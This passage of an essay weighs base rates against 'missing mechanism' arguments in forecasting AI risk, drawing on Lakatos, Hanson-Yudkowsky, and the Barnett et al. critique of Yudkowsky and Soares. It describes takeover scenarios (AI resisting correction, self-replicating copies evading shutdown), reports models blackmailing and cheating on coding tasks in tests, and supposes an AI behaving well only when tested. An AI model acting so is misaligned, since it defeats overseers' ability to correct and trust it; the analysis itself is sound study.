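AgentMa finds the same three moves behind such replies. The first is to talk about superintelligence, which puts the subject outside any sample of past cases. The second is to assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. The third is to find a new difference whenever it would help, which is always possible because nobody has specified the system in detail. AgentMa calls the resulting premise self-sealing because sceptics' evidence never bears on it and present AI systems never refute it. On this account, the premise explains why well-informed people who have the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

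The three examples are not equally good. In the first, the reply gives two specific differences that are both relevant to whether control would work. It is reasonable to argue that stronger prisoners are harder to guard. In the third, the sceptical argument relied on a claim about current systems, and five months later METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic that was relevant to that claim, so observations can count for or against self-improvement. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also named findings that would change their estimates, which people with an unshakeable premise could not do. AgentMa's charge does hold against the claim that a superintelligence would get around any limit, because no limit could be used to test that claim.

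AgentMa also argues that this style of reasoning predicts badly. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output. If people can't explain events that have already happened, they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone. The essay quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, which argued for years about questions such as whether Russia was a special case. None of them anticipated what Patel thinks mattered more for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. He fears that today's debates about AI may be missing something equally important.

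This is a good reason to distrust long chains of reasoning about society, but a weaker reason to distrust short ones about a mechanism that people understand. Dividing the credit for a past event among many causes can be harder than predicting the effect of one strong cause. Fermi, for example, predicted what his reactor would do before anyone had seen a reactor run.

### Putting AI in a class is a choice too

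Luci, a self-described autonomous AI agent, replied under the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*. It accepted that historians still dispute the causes of well-documented events, but argued that this also means nobody is entitled to be confident that AI belongs with past technologies. In its view, the evidence is compatible both with putting an unprecedented system into a reference class and with taking it out.

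This seems right for AI as a whole, and the conflict between classing AI as an invention and classing it as a successor species is an example. But it isn't right in general. When people agree about the causes at work, as they do for restaurants and student essays, keeping a case in its usual class needs much less defence than taking it out.

Luci then added a textbook argument for caution, that the uncertainty is wide and the possible loss enormous. The philosopher David Thorstad calls reasoning of this kind "the nontrivial probability gambit" and criticises it in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). In the version he discusses, a 1% chance that a high-stakes model is correct is enough to make the expected stakes high. But the 1% itself needs justifying. Someone could have claimed the same chance for polywater in 1969, and could claim it for any danger they can describe vividly.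 Caution may still be sensible, as it was for the biologists at Asilomar, but a decision to be cautious is not evidence of how likely the danger is.

The opposite mistake is just as bad. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes people who reason that because the future of AI is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

A second reader, Vivek S, replied to AgentMa that the right method depends on the question. The history of technology is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But it would be odd to conclude that AI cannot automate all intellectual work just because electricity, television and the telephone did not, since the mechanism by which AI could do so is much clearer. For a question such as how likely people are to lose control of their future, Vivek S sees no good alternative to reasoning from concepts, but admits that this is unreliable too.

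Electricity's failure to replace lawyers is not evidence about whether AI will, because nobody had reason to expect electricity to do so. But a mechanism can seem clear and still be too weak to matter, as with Teller's idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Forecasters therefore need a way to tell when a missing mechanism justifies setting aside the base rate.

### What makes a rescue ad hoc

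Philosophers of science have studied a very similar problem. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. But scientists rarely drop a good theory at the first result that contradicts it. Instead, they add an assumption that explains the result away. An assumption added only for that purpose is called ad hoc.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion, imagined a physicist who always finds an excuse for Newton's theory. When a planet strays from its predicted path, the physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. No telescope finds the second planet, so the physicist says that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no dust, so the physicist says that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.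 The physicist can continue like this indefinitely without giving up the theory.

Yet astronomers have been right to reason this way. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within one degree of the spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

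Both proposals were respectable, even though Vulcan does not exist, because astronomers could use them to work out where to look. Lakatos makes such predictions a requirement in *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), where a changed theory is acceptable only if it predicts something the old one did not and some of its new predictions turn out to be correct.

The missing-mechanism argument is often a rescue in this sense, because people use it to protect an expectation about AI from the harmless record of past inventions. By Lakatos's standard, the rescue is legitimate if the mechanism has consequences that people can look for. Szilard's idea did, since physicists could work out from it what kind of element to search for. In the bad form of the argument, the mechanism's only consequence is that the base rate no longer applies. Both forms lack past cases, so that lack doesn't show that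 an argument is bad.

A claim that nobody can test today may still be true. A supposed mechanism that fails Lakatos's standard gives forecasters no reason to move away from the base rate, but its failure doesn't show that the base rate is correct.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory of training is in practice unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite the behaviour of existing models, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues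 answer that these are human faults, so they fit the theory that AIs acquire human drives better than the theory that they acquire alien ones.

They also object to the book's claim that a model's friendliness is weak evidence because its developers trained it to sound friendly. They write that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people dismiss the poisoning theory based on a huge record of colleagues and cookies in which poisonings are extremely rare. No such record exists for systems more capable than the people around them, which is the situation in dispute.

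The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to both sides. If one person predicts that very capable AI will turn on people and another predicts that it will stay manageable, and both expect today's models to be mostly helpful, then the behavior of today's models doesn't favor either prediction. *Why They Disagree* sets out the argument of the investor Marc Andreessen, who concludes from the lack of testable hypotheses that the danger is unfounded speculation. But calling a claim unscientific doesn't make it improbable, and the claim that AI will remain safe at every level of ability is no easier to test.

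### Classes that no danger could join

Sceptics can hold on to a base rate despite the evidence as easily as others can set one aside. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses a common argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He says that people usually cite overpopulation or global cooling instead of coffee. He replies that people have also worried too little about things that did great harm, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To argue from past panics, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he thinks nobody has.

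Nobody calls a warning a "panic" after it comes true. Suppose that people issued 100 warnings about new products and 30 were correct. Those 30 would now belong to the history of public health, and people would remember only the other 70 as panics, so the rate of real danger among panics would be zero. Putting AI in that class assumes that the warnings about it are wrong. The same is true of "failed prophecies" and "predictions of doom", if the people making the list leave out the Black Death and the Second World War.

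In a comment on taw's *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a user called Roko suggested that reference classes work because objects with similar visible features tend to have similar hidden ones too. Restaurants of similar size in similar locations, for example, tend to have similar rents and numbers of customers. Sorting cases by how they ended gives up this advantage, because the cases may have nothing in common except the result.

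Even the record of false alarms is open to dispute. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 mentions that the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears about AI to fears about coffee, then challenges the belief that the old warnings were mistaken. Alexander notes that rulers feared coffee houses would foster revolution, and that people who met in them did help bring about the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. He admits that his own side argues the same way when it cites Rutherford's mistake about nuclear energy to show that experts can wrongly call something impossible.

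Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a more careful version of the sceptical class. Since the First World War, large numbers of people have believed that one technology or another was about to destroy civilisation, and none has. Most tellingly, the expected cause kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. People first expected nuclear bombs to end civilisation by blowing up its cities, then from 1950 by spreading lasting radiation, and from the 1980s by filling the upper atmosphere with soot and blocking out the sun. Fears about industry similarly moved from pollution to global warming.

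A conclusion that people keep after each mechanism proposed for it has failed deserves suspicion, for the reason Lakatos gave. But different people proposed these causes over several decades, sometimes because of new research, so they are not all attempts to rescue one argument. Palladium also counts some warnings as failures even though governments acted on them. By its own account, rich countries required factories to clean up their waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. A warning was not a false alarm if it led people to prevent the harm. Palladium accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its technical merits.

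A reference class can also be so broad that no new mechanism could exclude a technology from it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists what Narayanan and Kapoor regard as normal for a new technology: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, an early period of poor safety, and arms races between attack and defence. On their view, AI could produce all of these and still be normal. Their view does rule out an economy that doubles every few months, which would not fit the pattern of electricity or the car. A sceptic who went further and said that every technology has had some new mechanism, and that the world absorbed them all, would rule out nothing. In 1940 that sceptic would have treated the nuclear chain reaction as just another new feature of explosives.

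Hanson's own class shows the same tendency. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggests that the growth of the universe before animals existed may count as an earlier era, alongside farming and industry, though he calls the idea very speculative. It is hard to think of a cause that the early universe shares with industry, so it is just as hard to say which missing mechanism would exclude AI from the class.

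### Five tests

Nobody in the dispute has proposed the five tests below as a set, though each addresses a complaint that someone has made.

1. Did people name the mechanism before the base rate became inconvenient? If they did, they can't have invented it to escape the record.
2. Would the same exemption have covered past technologies that turned out to be ordinary? If so, the feature is too common to justify an exemption.
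3. Does another reference class contain the mechanism? If so, forecasters can replace the old rate instead of merely discarding it, as Meehl's sociologist could do for the broken leg.
4. Is there a measurable quantity that decides whether the mechanism matters, like the number of neutrons in a chain reaction?
5. Does the speaker also accept new features that point the other way? AI developers can test and retrain a system before they release it, for example, which nobody could do with rabbits.

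Passing all five would show that there is a real reason to set the base rate aside, but the forecast could still be wrong, and the size of the effect would still have to be worked out. Dated predictions are a further check. For example, Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

### Self-improvement, copying and "it will find a way"

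| Test | Self-improvement | Copying | "Superintelligence will find a way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named early | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 2. Would not have exempted ordinary technologies | Passes if AI does the research itself | Labour passes if AI can do most jobs; self-replication fails | Fails |
| 3. Another class contains it | Undecided | Passes | Undecided |
| 4. Measurable quantity | Passes | Passes | Fails |
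| 5. Accepts opposing features | Undecided | Passes for labour; undecided for self-replication | Fails |

Good described self-improving machines in 1965, forty years before Hanson asked Yudkowsky for a record of similar predictions, so nobody invented the idea to answer Hanson. The result of the second test depends on the wording of the mechanism. "It helps to improve itself" would have exempted compilers and chip-design software, which turned out to be ordinary, while "it does the research on its own successor" would not have. Advocates who use the narrower wording to take AI out of the class of past technologies can't then count every programmer's assistant as proof that the mechanism has arrived.

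The third test is harder to score. In a 2008 exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson proposed a reference class of tools that help to improve each other. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. His best example of a failure was Engelbart's laboratory. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson asked why a small group of AIs should do better.

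Yudkowsky answered that projects differ in how quickly their output becomes an input to further work, and that Engelbart's tools left most of the thinking to people. That difference is relevant and removes Engelbart from the class. The class still exists, but Hanson did not count the bursts that fizzled out, and nobody else has, so his figure of three can't be turned into a rate.

Self-improvement passes the fourth test because the returns parameter determines whether a closed loop speeds up. Current estimates of that parameter fall on both sides of 1, so the forecast is uncertain, but this doesn't count against the argument's form.

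The answer to the fifth test depends on whom you ask. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars and aircraft became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that language models became far more controllable in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this process will stop working. In their view, an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but past some point any attempt to do either would succeed. Methods that people could test only on weaker systems would then have to work the first time.

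This reply is also a missing-mechanism argument. The reference class is the record of safety fixes on existing models, and the missing cause is a model's ability to defeat the people trying to fix it. Barnett and colleagues deny that there will be a sharp boundary. They say that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but still can't take over the world, and that AI systems should pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems. How much that stage helps depends on how long it lasts. Developers may have years to learn from partly dangerous systems if software improvement slows down after each doubling, but they may have only months if it speeds up. The disagreement therefore depends on the returns parameter and on whether fixes found on one generation of models still work on the next, which developers can check as they go.

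Copying does somewhat better. Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions cites a 1994 work by Hanson for the claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. That was long before the present argument over whether AI will make growth depart from its 2% record. John von Neumann was working out how a machine could build a copy of itself in the late 1940s. Ease of copying alone would have exempted every audio player from the base rate, so the claim about labour passes the second test only when the software can also do most jobs. Self-replication fails that test because it would have exempted the Slammer worm, which was only a costly nuisance.

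That failure matters little, because other classes contain the mechanism. Labour grew along with output until about 1880, and we have records of how far computer worms, pathogens and introduced species spread. For labour, the quantities to measure also include the cost of running one more AI worker and the share of tasks left to people. For self-replication, the main one is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. Nobody has measured that outside a laboratory, though tests of the separate abilities involved give some idea of it.

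Erdil and Besiroglu pass the fifth test because their 2023 case for explosive growth also weighed the bottlenecks that might prevent it. Two years later they helped write the attack on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two positions are consistent, since they objected to mechanisms that nobody can test. Only some people who worry about self-replication mention the practical obstacles that a runaway AI would face.

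The claim that a superintelligence will find some unspecified way around an obstacle fails the first test because people usually make it after somebody has named the obstacle, and the same words would fit any other. It fails the second because promoters have said much the same about human ingenuity, and they were right about aeroplanes but wrong about perpetual motion. An advocate can answer that no past inventor was superhuman, but that leaves open which obstacles a superhuman inventor could overcome, and perpetual motion would presumably remain impossible.

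Some classes might contain the mechanism, but their results are mixed. People are far more intelligent than any microbe or insect. They have eradicated smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, but after decades of trying they have not eradicated polio or the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Advocates may say that the gap between a superintelligence and people would be wider or of a different kind. Without a measure of the gap, nobody can tell whether these cases are a fair guide, and the claim fails the fourth test for the same reason. It fails the fifth because advocates treat testing and retraining as two more obstacles for the system to get around.

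Forecasters can avoid this problem by specifying the missing mechanism. For example, someone might claim that an AI could recognise when developers are testing it and behave well only then. Developers can look for that ability in existing models, measure whether it is growing, and check whether their tests still work.
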